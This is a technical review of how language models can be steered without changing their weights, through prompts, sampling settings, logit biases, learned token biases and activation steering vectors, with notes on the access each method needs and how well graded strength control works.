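# Steering language models without changing their weights: methods, required access and control of strength

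## What a user can reach: text, token scores, activations or weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how likely each continuation is. The standard way to change a model's behavior is to train it further, which changes the weights. Other methods leave the weights as they are and act while the model runs. A user can write instructions. A program can raise or lower the scores the model gives to possible next words, or shift them by the difference between the scores of two smaller models. Whoever runs the model can also add a vector, an ordered list of numbers, to the intermediate values the model computes. Developers use such methods to make replies shorter, more formal or less flattering, and to make refusals more or less common.

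The steering methods a person can use depend on what they can access. A customer who sends text to a company's server may get only text back, while a researcher who runs the model on her own machines can also reach its token scores, activations and weights.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, which the model looks up. Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers.

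That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The stream passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer computes two things from the stream and adds both to it. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step processes each position on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the stream at one position, a layer does this:

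h ← h + attention(h and the streams at earlier positions)

h ← h + feedforward(h)

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A user can add a vector in the same way, and all later layers then take the altered stream as input. The intermediate numbers in the stream and elsewhere in the model are called activations. The model computes them anew for each text, while its weights stay the same.

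After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a large matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Out comes one raw score per token, its logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding 5 to all three logits would change nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Many interfaces report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities. A log-probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the gap between two log-probabilities is also the gap between the two logits.

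In the last step, sampling, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Some settings change the draw. Temperature divides every logit before softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between logits and changes the example's probabilities to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Google describes top-p sampling as taking tokens from the most probable downwards until their probabilities add up to the chosen value p.

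### Odds and log-odds

Much of the work on controlling models measures effects in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. For a single token, softmax gives

log-odds of token i = z_i − ln(sum of exp(z_j) over all the other tokens j)

Adding a number b to one token's logit, while leaving the others unchanged, raises that token's log-odds by b and so multiplies its odds by exp(b). In the three-token example, adding 1 to the middle logit multiplies that token's odds by 2.718, from 0.324 to 0.881, and raises its probability from 24.5% to 46.8%.

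Adding a fixed amount to a token's log-odds changes its probability by an amount that depends on the starting probability. An increase of one unit takes a token from 1% to 2.7%, from 50% to 73.1%, or from 99% to 99.6%. A plot of probability against the size of the increase is therefore S-shaped, even though each unit has the same effect on the log-odds. This relationship is exact only for one token at one step, whereas politeness or caution is spread over many tokens and many steps, each of which depends on the ones before.

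### Four levels of access

With text-only access, a user can only send and read text. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators of AI models work through an external interface of this general kind and cannot see weights, activations or intermediate computations.

Token-score access also lets the user read or adjust some or all of the next-token scores. Reading and adjusting are separate permissions, and either may be limited to a few tokens. An interface that returns the 20 likeliest tokens at each position leaves out more than 99.9% of Llama's vocabulary. Partial scores are still useful. If a model answers "yes" to a question 1% of the time, a text-only user who collects a thousand replies will count about ten, give or take three, while a user with log-probabilities can get the figure from one request. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous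 Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for giving evaluators logits and log-probabilities because they show a model's tendencies more accurately than repeated sampling.

Activation access lets the user read and change activations while the model runs. In practice, the user either runs the model or works with a host who has built controls for this. Weight access means having the weights themselves. It also gives the user access to text, token scores and activations, because they can run the model with any code.

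| Intervention | Lowest level of access | What the user must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | Text only | The prompt |
| Temperature, top-k, top-p | Token scores | A sampling setting, or the scores themselves |
| Logit bias (a fixed number added to chosen tokens' logits) | Token scores | Adjustable scores for those tokens |
| Proxy tuning (a shift by the difference between two small models' logits) | Token scores | Scores for the whole vocabulary, at every step |
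| Steering vector (a direction added to the residual stream) | Activations | The residual stream of the running model |
| Further training or direct editing | Weights | The weights, or a host who trains on the customer's behalf |

### "Weight-free" and "black-box" are different claims

A weight-free intervention, meaning one that leaves the model's weights unchanged, can still require more than black-box access, which only lets a person submit inputs and observe outputs. Activation steering is weight-free, but only whoever runs the model can apply it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) accordingly presents it as a white-box method, in contrast to audits that use only inputs and outputs. The paper used steering vectors to test models for bias and often found substantial bias where the input-output test showed little.

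A user can also change a model's weights without seeing them, for example through a hosted fine-tuning service. *Expanding External Access* classifies the ability to fine-tune on custom data as "grey-box", a middle category, along with access to log-probabilities and neuron activations.

"Grey-box" is the most ambiguous of these terms. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses it for a black box that also returns some additional information, such as the probability of an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployment's records (logs, system prompts, document stores and traces of tool calls) but not to the model's internals. Depending on the definition, a "grey-box" investigator might be able to add a steering vector or might be unable to see even one token score.

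The label "black-box" is also an unreliable guide to the access a method needs. The literature on proxy tuning calls the large model a black box because the method never accesses its weights, but the method needs that model's score for every token in the vocabulary at every step, which a text-only user doesn't have. Whether a "black-box" method will work on a commercial model depends on which scores the method needs and which ones the provider returns.

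### What providers expose in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of the company's two main text interfaces, documents the widest set of controls. It lists log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, a logit bias between −100 and 100 for any chosen token, and a temperature between 0 and 2. It also lists two settings that do not act on individual tokens. Reasoning effort, with seven values from "none" to "max", constrains how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and verbosity (low, medium or high) constrains the length of the answer. However, the page notes that support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, and most of the token-level controls are no longer available for those models.

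Access to log-probabilities in GPT-6 depends on reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from requests unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so they never provide log-probabilities; OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra in its entry of 3 September. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do support "none", and OpenAI's wording does not rule out log-probabilities in that mode. EvoLink's *GPT All-Model API*, a reseller's documentation, states that log-probabilities work on these three models only with reasoning off. The default effort is medium, so developers have to turn reasoning off themselves.

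GPT-6 therefore follows the older pattern, in which OpenAI's reasoning models don't return log-probabilities, with exceptions when reasoning is off. Developers on OpenAI's forum, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, trace this restriction to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. EvoLink lists log-probabilities as available on GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 and unavailable on GPT-5.5 and 5.6. Requests can fail even on models that formally support log-probabilities. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer got five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1 but server errors from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when requesting two or more. A later post reports success with 20 alternatives on GPT-5.4 and an error on GPT-5.4-mini.

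Support for logit bias is less clear. In August 2025, Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, listed logit bias and log-probabilities among the parameters that reasoning models do not support. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide and the changelog entry for Astra do not include logit bias in their lists of parameters to remove. The general warning about reasoning models still applies, so a developer who wants to rely on logit bias with GPT-6 should first test it on the exact model and effort setting.

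Anthropic gives users less access at the token level. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* compares that model with the current line-up. It lists a default effort level for each model but has no entry for log-probabilities or logit bias. Thinking, Anthropic's name for the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. According to LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to many providers, Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p. OpenRouter, a similar service, records that Claude Opus 4.7 had already dropped temperature, top-p and top-k and gained an extra effort level.

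Developers have also lost some text-level control. They used to be able to "prefill" a reply by writing its first few words, which the model then had to continue. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists prefilling among requests that return an error and recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead, which is the standing text a developer places ahead of the conversation. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* likewise rules out requests that end with the model's own turn.

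Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, according to the change log for its Gemini models (Google, 2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash silently ignores these values if a request still contains them, but it returns an error for custom frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition. The developer Vincent Schmalbach notes in a blog post that a request can stay valid while losing a control its author expected. A researcher who varied temperature from 0 to 2 on such a model would see no effect and might mistake that for a finding. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* recommends using a thinking level of low, medium or high together with a fixed output format instead.

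Google has kept log-probabilities available for longer. A March 2026 reference page for its cloud service still lists fields for them. According to a developer's report, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, they are available through the older request format on that service but not the newer one. Neither source establishes whether they are available for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October.

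All three companies have been replacing numerical control over token scores with a few named settings and plain-language instructions. Customers of the strongest hosted models mostly have text-only access and a setting for effort. For those who wanted log-probabilities as a measure of confidence, the loss is smaller than it looks, because when a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer token depends on the particular reasoning that came before it. Another run might reach a different answer with an equally high probability.

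### Activation control as a hosted service

None of the settings above gives users access to the activations. The term "steering" can be misleading, since OpenAI's GPT-6 guide advertises "mid-turn steering", which means sending the model further text instructions while it works.

A customer can still control activations without holding the weights if the host builds an interface for it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, built a service named Ember, which it described as the first hosted interface of its kind. Ember ran two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire had trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of such models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Many of these directions, or "features", correspond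 to something a person can name, such as conciseness or technical explanation. The customer searched for a feature and set its strength, and Goodfire's servers changed the activations accordingly during generation.

Goodfire called it "a challenge" to choose the right features at the right strength in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B, so it offered an automatic mode that proposed both from a short written request. It also promoted conditional steering, in which the service strengthens a feature tied to refusal only when it detects the activation pattern of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training).

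Ember's current status is uncertain. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a third-party profile with a score dated October 2026, still lists the Ember interface and a pricing plan for it. But it also reports that Goodfire is moving its interpretability work into Silico, a platform that covers language models, life sciences, robotics and vision. The profile does not say whether Ember accepts new customers. Anyone planning to depend on Ember should ask Goodfire, or download an open model and run the intervention directly.

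Goodfire could offer Ember for Llama because Meta publishes Llama's weights. No outside company can do the same for GPT-6 or Claude, because their activations exist only on machines that OpenAI, Anthropic and their cloud partners control.

### Why someone who holds the weights might still leave them alone

Someone with a full copy of a model could train it to behave differently, but storage is one reason to hesitate. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, and so does each version fully retrained for a desired behaviour. A steering vector for the same model has 8,192 numbers and fits in 16 kilobytes.

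Training also takes more memory than running a model. A common recipe for full training uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weights, their gradients (how the error changes as each weight changes) and the optimizer's running averages. For 70 billion weights, that is over a terabyte, not counting activations. Writing an instruction requires no training, and making a simple steering vector requires only running the model on a set of examples and averaging the results.

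These two arguments are weaker now because low-rank adapters cut both storage and memory by a large factor. These adapters are small matrices that a developer adds to the model and trains while the original weights stay frozen. They still require a training run and suitable data.

That objection applies less to reversibility. Setting a steering vector's strength to zero restores the original model exactly, and intermediate strengths require no retraining. A developer can also remove an adapter cleanly or scale it down. A developer can undo full retraining only if they have kept the old weights, and blending the old and new weights requires both sets.

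A server usually runs many people's requests together through a single copy of the weights, because loading a separate 140-gigabyte copy for each customer would be too expensive. Editing that copy changes the replies of everyone on the server. A shift in token scores or a vector added to the residual stream can apply to just one request in the batch, so one customer can get terse answers while another gets formal ones from the same weights.

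## Asking for more or less of a behaviour in words

Even a user with only text access to a language model can give it instructions. Instructions can clearly turn a behavior on or off. For example, a user who asks for a formal letter gets one. It is less clear that they can set the degree of a behavior, so that a user can get a letter that is only a little formal, or seven drafts that go from casual to stiff in even steps. The effort and verbosity settings of hosted models give some control over degree, but each covers a single behavior that the provider chose.

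Prompts can partly control how strongly a model shows a behaviour. How well they do so depends on what "control" means and who scores the result. Papers that propose other controls tend to start from the premise that prompts can't do this. According to *DIAL* (2026), which trains an add-on to provide such control, prompting "does not reliably provide fine-grained control" over how closely a model follows an instruction.

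### Writing the request and scoring the reply

The simplest way to ask for more or less of a behaviour is with an adverb. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, 2025) had models rewrite texts to be "slightly" or "much" more formal, and used no adverb for changes in between. A user can also give the level as a number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, 2026) tested lines such as "formality: 2/7". The longest form is a rubric that describes each level. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (*SAC*, 2025) chose adjectives for every level of every trait; warmth, for example, runs from "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic" at level 1 to "extremely warm, deeply empathetic" at level 5. All of these are forms of prompting and need only text access.

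Scoring is harder, because there is no standard measure of warmth. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing attributes that a formula can measure, such as word count or reading grade (which depends on sentence length and syllables per word). Most other researchers have a second language model rate each reply. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines GPT-4 with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players from their game results. Some researchers instead give the model a personality questionnaire and score its answers. This is easy to do, but a model can choose "extremely warm" on a questionnaire without changing how it writes.

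### Order, even spacing and agreement

Asking for a behavior by numbered level can succeed or fail in several ways. Suppose a user asks for level k on a scale of 1 to 5, and let m(k) be the average amount of the behavior in the replies, measured on the same scale.

- Order: m(1) < m(2) < m(3) < m(4) < m(5)
- Even spacing: m(k + 1) − m(k) is the same for every k
- Agreement: m(k) = k

Agreement between the requested and obtained levels implies correct order and even spacing, but a model can achieve both without agreement. Suppose a model is asked for levels 1 to 5 and its replies average 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. The correlation between the requested and obtained levels is exactly 1, but a user who asks for 1 gets 3.8 on average.

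The choice of statistic therefore matters, because Spearman's rank correlation measures only order, while Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line with any slope except zero. To test agreement, a researcher has to check that the slope is 1 and that the line is at the right height. Zhou and colleagues made a related distinction in 2024 by measuring the range, calibration and consistency of the result separately.

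### When the model scores itself

The best results for graded prompting come from questionnaires. Chittem and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the sixteen personality traits of an established psychological inventory. Each prompt defined a trait, listed the adjectives for its levels and set one level. It ended with a question, such as how often the model cheers people up, to be answered from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). The researchers used only levels 1, 3 and 5 of the five-level scale. At each setting they asked about all sixteen traits, for a total of 11,520 questions per model.

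In all three models, scores for the chosen trait were much lower at level 1 than when no level was set, about the same at level 3 and much higher at level 5. The scores were in the right order and fairly evenly spaced, but a model could do very well on this test by repeating the number in the prompt, because the levels and the model's answers both run from 1 to 5.

Chittem and colleagues also conclude that graded prompts beat an older on/off method, which gives the model a paragraph describing someone with the trait, but they tested the two methods with different questionnaires. Under the older method, Claude's score for the requested trait fell for 11 of the 16 traits and Gemini's for 10. On the questionnaire used for that method, Claude scored 4.90 out of 5 for warmth before anyone asked it to be warm, so its score had almost no room to rise. On the questionnaire used for graded prompts,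 it started at 3.20.

Related traits also changed, with requests for more warmth lowering reserve and distrust. The researchers take this as a sign that models have a coherent internal picture of personality. They may be right, but they told the model in the prompt that adjusting one trait may affect others, which makes this result more likely.

*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) puts numeric values for the Big Five personality traits into the prompt. Pearson correlations between these values and the model's questionnaire scores mostly exceeded 0.85, but they depended on wording. For openness in Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.486 with a bare description of the trait and 0.823 with a more detailed one. These figures are good evidence that the scores tend to rise with the requested values. They do not show that the scores match those values, since a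 high correlation is compatible with almost any slope.

### When someone else scores the text

Control is weaker when the score comes from the writing itself. Zhang and colleagues used 100 writing prompts and 30 combinations of style preferences, and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for each attribute at levels from 1 to 7. GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each text showed the attribute, also from 1 to 7. With plain prompting, the rating rose by an average of 0.32 points for each extra level requested. Going from 1 to 7 therefore raised the rating by about 1.9 points rather than the 6 requested.

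The rating model agreed only moderately with three of the researchers on 126 texts that they also rated (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Random errors in its ratings would not lower the slope, but a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale would, so the true slope may be somewhat above 0.32. That tendency would have to be very strong to reduce a slope of 1 to 0.32.

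*DIAL* ran harsher tests on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The prompts asked for concepts such as "Shakespeare" at a level given as a number out of 2, a number out of 10, or words from "very slightly" to "extremely". Two other models rated how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The score changed by only 0.10 to 0.21 points between the lowest and highest levels. The rank correlation between level and score was 0.21 to 0.40, so asking for a higher level did not reliably produce a higher score.

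Including the instruction at all had a far larger effect than changing the level it stated. With no instruction, the model scored about 0.14. When asked to follow the instruction "very slightly", it scored 1.15 from one rater and 1.49 from the other. The same pattern appeared with seven personas, including humorous and impolite. Changing the stated level moved the score by at most 6.6 points out of 100, and the lowest level had nearly the full effect of an ordinary prompt.

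This baseline is tough and arguably unfair. The sentence about the level followed a complete prompt that GPT-4o mini had written to bring out the concept, so the model received a strong instruction and then a weak request to hold back. Someone who wanted only a hint of Shakespeare would not write a prompt that way. The prompt also had no rubric describing what a low level should look like, whereas Chittem and colleagues supplied one.

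Chang and colleagues avoided rating models altogether. They rescaled reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length so that each ran from 0 to 1 over typical texts. "Slightly" stood for a change below 0.2 and "much" for a change above 0.5. They then defined miscalibration as the error along the requested direction divided by the size of the request. For a single attribute this is

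miscalibration = |requested change − obtained change| / |requested change|

A user who asks for 0.4 more formality and gets 0.2 more has a miscalibration of 0.5. Over 2,048 rewriting goals, the median was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. The larger model did better, but its typical error was still almost half of the intended change. The researchers note that some error is inevitable because a model can't know exactly how much a user means by "slightly". To reduce this effect, they sorted the requested and actual changes into the same coarse bins, based on the adverbs. More specific instructions and telling the model to explain its edits did not solve the problem.

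Model size probably explains some of the gap between these results and the questionnaires, since Chittem and colleagues used much larger models than the *DIAL* tests did and performance improved from 8B to 70B. The scoring looks like a bigger cause. None of these experiments used the hosted models current in late 2026, which may well follow a graded request more closely.

### The requested level inside the model

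A number in the prompt may affect a model's computation even if the model fails to adjust its writing to match. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of such an effect in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They told 25 open models, with 4 to 744 billion parameters, to copy out a neutral sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread, "at intensity 3 out of 4". The written output was the same at every level, so any effect had to appear in the activations.

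To measure it, the researchers built a direction for each concept. For bread, they recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. They then projected the residual stream onto that direction at each token of the copied sentence. A larger projection means bread is more strongly present. For each pairing of the 50 sentences with the ten concepts, they calculated the rank correlation between the requested intensity and the projection. They averaged these correlations into a score they call Dial Rank (unrelated to *DIAL*).

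Dial Rank was 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the median across the 25 models was 0.85. OpenAI's two open models scored lowest, at 0.38 and 0.35. Size did not predict the score, and GLM 5.2, the largest model, got 0.50. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers measured each model at the layer where it scored highest. Dial Rank also measures only order, so a tiny response gets the top score if it is perfectly ordered.

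Numbers worked better than adverbs here. "Think intensely" raised the projection in some models, did little in others, and lowered it in Mistral Small 3.1. In the *DIAL* tests, though, verbal levels did at least as well as numbers in most comparisons. There is no good general rule about which to use.

Gemma 2 9B was tested in both studies. When it was asked to think about bread at four levels of intensity, its activations reflected the levels in almost perfect order. When it was asked to write like Shakespeare at a given level, the text hardly changed with the level. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that the model has less trouble interpreting the number than adjusting its prose to match. The request in Kowalski and colleagues' experiment needs only text access, but seeing its effect requires access to activations. A customer of a hosted model could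 therefore send the same instruction but would be unable to tell whether it had worked.

The claim that prompts offer no continuous control is too strong. Models often put levels in the right order, very clearly in questionnaires and activations but much less so in free writing. Where researchers scored the text itself, the change obtained was far from the change requested, as skeptics claim. Researchers have barely tested whether equal steps in the request produce equal steps in the output. Chittem and colleagues tried only three levels, and a slope of 0.32 could come from six equal steps or from one jump in the middle.

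### Asking for exact wording instead of an amount

A model that controls the amount of a behaviour poorly may still control its details well. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark with three levels that differ in how specific the request is rather than how intense. The first level sets a broad aim, such as writing more redundantly. The second fixes the manner, such as restating each point straight away in other words. The third fixes the wording, so that the reply has to contain "(i.e.,". The benchmark has 72 such targets across language features, sentiment and personality. GPT-4.1-mini scores each reply from 0 to 4 for meeting the target, for following the user's request and for fluency.

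Plain prompts remained effective at every level. On Gemma 2 9B, their combined score averaged 2.96 for broad aims, 3.21 for manner and 3.12 for exact wording. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on exact wording in the language category (2.10), but adding three worked examples to the prompt raised that to 3.15. On Gemma, difference-of-means steering vectors, which need activation access, scored 2.76 for broad aims but 0.07 for exact wording.

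A user can take advantage of this by replacing a vague amount with something countable. For example, they can ask for "three paragraphs" instead of "slightly more concise", which doesn't specify a length. Zhang and colleagues' system uses sliders for tone but puts a paragraph count into the prompt as text. Models still make mistakes on checkable instructions. In the *DIAL* tests, six small models satisfied every such instruction in 53% to 83% of 541 prompts, depending on the model.

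People can also make up for weak graded control by reading the result and asking again. Zhang and colleagues gave 12 participants a target text and 15 minutes to reproduce its style by prompting Qwen3-8B, the same model that had a slope of 0.32. Participants matched 3.31 of 4 style preferences on average with an ordinary chat window and 3.61 with sliders. This modest improvement suggests that weak graded control matters most when nobody reads the draft, as in an automated pipeline.

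### Adding a numerical dial to an instruction

Zhang and colleagues' sliders and the adherence levels in *DIAL* rest on the same idea, and neither is plain prompting. Both start by running the model twice at each step, once with the instruction and once without it. The instruction's effect on a token is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Multiplying that difference by a number α gives a dial:

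log p_α = log p_without + α × (log p_with − log p_without) + a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 0 the instruction has no effect, at α = 1 the model behaves as if it had read an ordinary prompt, and above 1 the effect is stronger than the prompt alone can produce. If only two tokens are possible and the instruction raises one of them from 1% to 20%, that token has a probability of 4.8% at α = 0.5, 55% at 1.5 and 86% at 2. Each increase of 0.5 in α adds the same amount to the token's log-odds.

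Zhang and colleagues apply this formula without training. It roughly doubled the slope of the ratings, from 0.32 to 0.61. This test somewhat overstates the improvement, because α ranged from −10 to 10, and negative values push the text away from the attribute. The slider that participants used covers only 0 to 3.

Running the model twice per token is slow, so *DIAL* trains a small extra network, an adapter, to reproduce the formula's effect in a single run. The language model's own weights stay frozen, but the adapter adds 20.6 million parameters for Gemma 2 9B and takes about four hours to train on one high-end graphics processor. The adapter takes the instruction and the value of α as input and edits the residual stream at one layer for every token. It also reuses some of that layer's weights, so in practice its user needs a copy of the model.

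| Method | What the level changes | Access needed | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded prompts, as in Chittem and colleagues | The words of the prompt | Text only | None |
| Sliders in Zhang and colleagues | The size of a shift in token scores | Token scores for the whole vocabulary | None |
| *DIAL* | The size of an edit to the residual stream | Activations, and in practice the weights | An adapter; the model stays frozen |

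The trained dial gets the order right, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between level and concept score, against 0.4 at best for prompts that stated a level. Its spacing is uneven, however. At α = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the concept score was 0.20, 0.93, 1.29 and 1.42 out of 2, so the first increase was about six times as large as the last. Agreement is undefined, because α specifies a mixture of two predictions and not an amount of Shakespeare. A user who wants a reply halfway up the concept scale would still have to try several values of α and measure the results.

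## Adjusting token scores without a second model

The numerical dials described above change token scores by comparing two runs of the model, one with an instruction and one without it. The simplest adjustment adds a chosen number to the logits of a few chosen tokens, which requires no comparison.

### One bias, different effects

A logit bias of b multiplies a token's odds by exp(b), so a bias of 2 multiplies them by 7.39 at every step. This raises a token's probability from 1% to about 6.9%, or from 50% to about 88%.

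The same setting can therefore have very different effects within a single reply. Suppose a developer wants a livelier tone and gives the exclamation mark a bias of 2. Its probability might rise from 50% to 88% after "Happy birthday", but only from 0.01% to 0.07% in the middle of a clause. Over a thousand such mid-clause positions, even this small increase would raise the average number of misplaced exclamation marks from 0.1 to 0.7.

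The effects of extreme values are easier to predict. A bias of −100 makes a token practically impossible. Adding 100 to the scores of both "yes" and "no" limits the next token to those two without changing their relative odds.

The right tokens can be hard to identify. "Thanks" and "thanks" are different tokens, and adding a space in front of either usually produces another token. A long word may be split into pieces that also occur in unrelated words, so a bias against one piece affects those words too.

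### Learning a bias for every token

In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learn a single vector δ from data, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. They add this vector to the logits at every step, regardless of context. The user supplies a reward, a score for each complete answer.

They start from the correction that an ideal method would make. It should raise the average reward while keeping the model close to its original behavior, and a number τ sets how heavily departures count. The solution multiplies the probability of each complete answer by exp(reward/τ). To generate from that new distribution one token at a time, a program would use

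ideal logit of y = original logit of y + ln Z(context, y)

where Z is the average of exp(reward/τ) if the model writes token y next and then finishes the answer normally. In their accuracy experiments, Z is simply the chance of a correct final answer after y. If that chance is 40% after one token and 20% after another, the first gains ln 2, or 0.69, relative to the second.

Calculating Z for every context would be hopelessly expensive, so Cohen and colleagues average over contexts. They sample many answers from the unmodified model, score them, and pick random positions in each. Their estimate for token y is

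Ẑ(y) = average over all positions of [exp(reward/τ) / p(y | context) if the token there is y, otherwise 0]

δ(y) = ln(a + Ẑ(y)) − a constant

Dividing by the token's probability stops common tokens from scoring well just because they are common. A token that the model had a 1% chance of writing is weighted by 100 when it appears. This also makes the estimates for rare tokens noisy, since a single chance appearance can change the score a lot. The small number *a* keeps tokens that never appeared from getting a bias of minus infinity.

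A single vector equals the ideal correction if

ln Z(context, y) = δ(y) + c(context)

for every context the model can reach. The term c raises all logits equally, so softmax cancels it. In other words, the advantage of one token over another has to be the same everywhere. Formatting habits may come close to that. The digit 7 does not, because it is right in one sum and wrong in the next.

When the condition holds only approximately, the paper gives a lower bound on the improvement in average reward:

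improvement ≥ (V/R) × (1 − exp(−R/τ)) − R × ε × √(T/8)

R is the range of the reward, V is the average variance in reward among answers to the same question, and T is the number of tokens in an answer. The error ε limits how far the fixed vector can be from the ideal correction in any context, measured across the whole vocabulary. The first term is the minimum gain from the ideal method, and the second is the largest possible loss from using a fixed vector.

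The bound is of little practical use as a guarantee, so the case for the method has to rest on its results. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is at most 0.25. If answers have 1,024 tokens, √(T/8) is 11.3, so the bound stays above zero only if ε, the combined error over Llama's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, is below about 0.022. The theorem also assumes a reward with a finite range, but the accuracy experiments used a logarithmic reward that is minus infinity for a wrong answer.

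Those results are modest. On 5,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, the vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1%, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 34.8%, well within the uncertainty of ±2.5 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain is three more correct answers.

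The vector mostly learned how to end a response. It raised the scores of the end-of-text token and the word "Problem", which the test setup treated as a signal to stop. It lowered the scores of tokens such as "Question" and "Lesson", which tend to begin a new exercise or textbook prose. Since the grader marks a response wrong if it can't extract an answer, some of the gain may come from cleaner endings rather than better mathematics. The vector also learned irrelevant text from web pages in the training data, such as "Keywords" and "Personal".

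Cohen and colleagues also learned vectors that reward short answers. Mean length on MATH fell from 941 to 864 tokens for Llama and from 316 to 299 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-4B it barely changed, at 1,018 tokens, close to the limit of 1,024. Training an adapter with reinforcement learning shortened answers far more, to 466 tokens for Llama and 276 for Qwen. The number τ roughly controls answer length. As it falls, answers first get shorter without losing accuracy, and then the model starts to stop too early. One token that the vector suppressed was "Check", so answers are shorter partly because the model skips verification.

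The paper calls its method black-box, but the method needs access to token scores at two points. The estimate requires the probability of each sampled token, which many hosted reasoning models do not return. Applying the vector requires a bias on every token in the vocabulary, which the researchers added on open models with vLLM, a program for running models on one's own hardware. A shorter list of biases might work on a more limited interface, because only 1.3% of the entries in the accuracy vector, or roughly 1,700 tokens, were at least five times the median size. The researchers did not test a vector shortened this way, but they did test one with 32 values shared among groups of similar tokens, and its results stayed close to those of the unmodified model.

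### Favoring words typical of a style

A user who wants simple or polite text may have plenty of examples of it but no reward to optimize. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, a method that computes token scores from counts in labeled text. For each token, SWAI takes the log-odds in texts with the wanted label and subtracts the log-odds in all other texts. It then divides the difference by its standard error so that rare words don't get extreme scores by chance. In a corpus of requests on Wikipedia, "Thanks" and "please" score high for politeness and "why" scores high for impoliteness. The full stop has the second-highest score for elementary news articles, presumably because their sentences are short.

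During generation, SWAI considers only the model's 100 most likely next tokens, ranks them by score and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top 50. If those 50 tokens had a combined probability of 50%, this raises it to 82%. Restricting the bias to likely candidates prevents the stray exclamation marks in the earlier example, or at least makes them much rarer.

An and colleagues tested SWAI on rewriting articles at three reading levels, using GPT-4o to judge the level of each result. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o assigned the intended level to 84.5% of texts, compared with 37.1% when the researchers used only a prompt. For three levels of politeness, the figures were 77.2% with SWAI and 56.7% with only a prompt. Human readers recognized the intended reading level less often than GPT-4o, in 63% to 78% of cases depending on the level, but far more often than chance.

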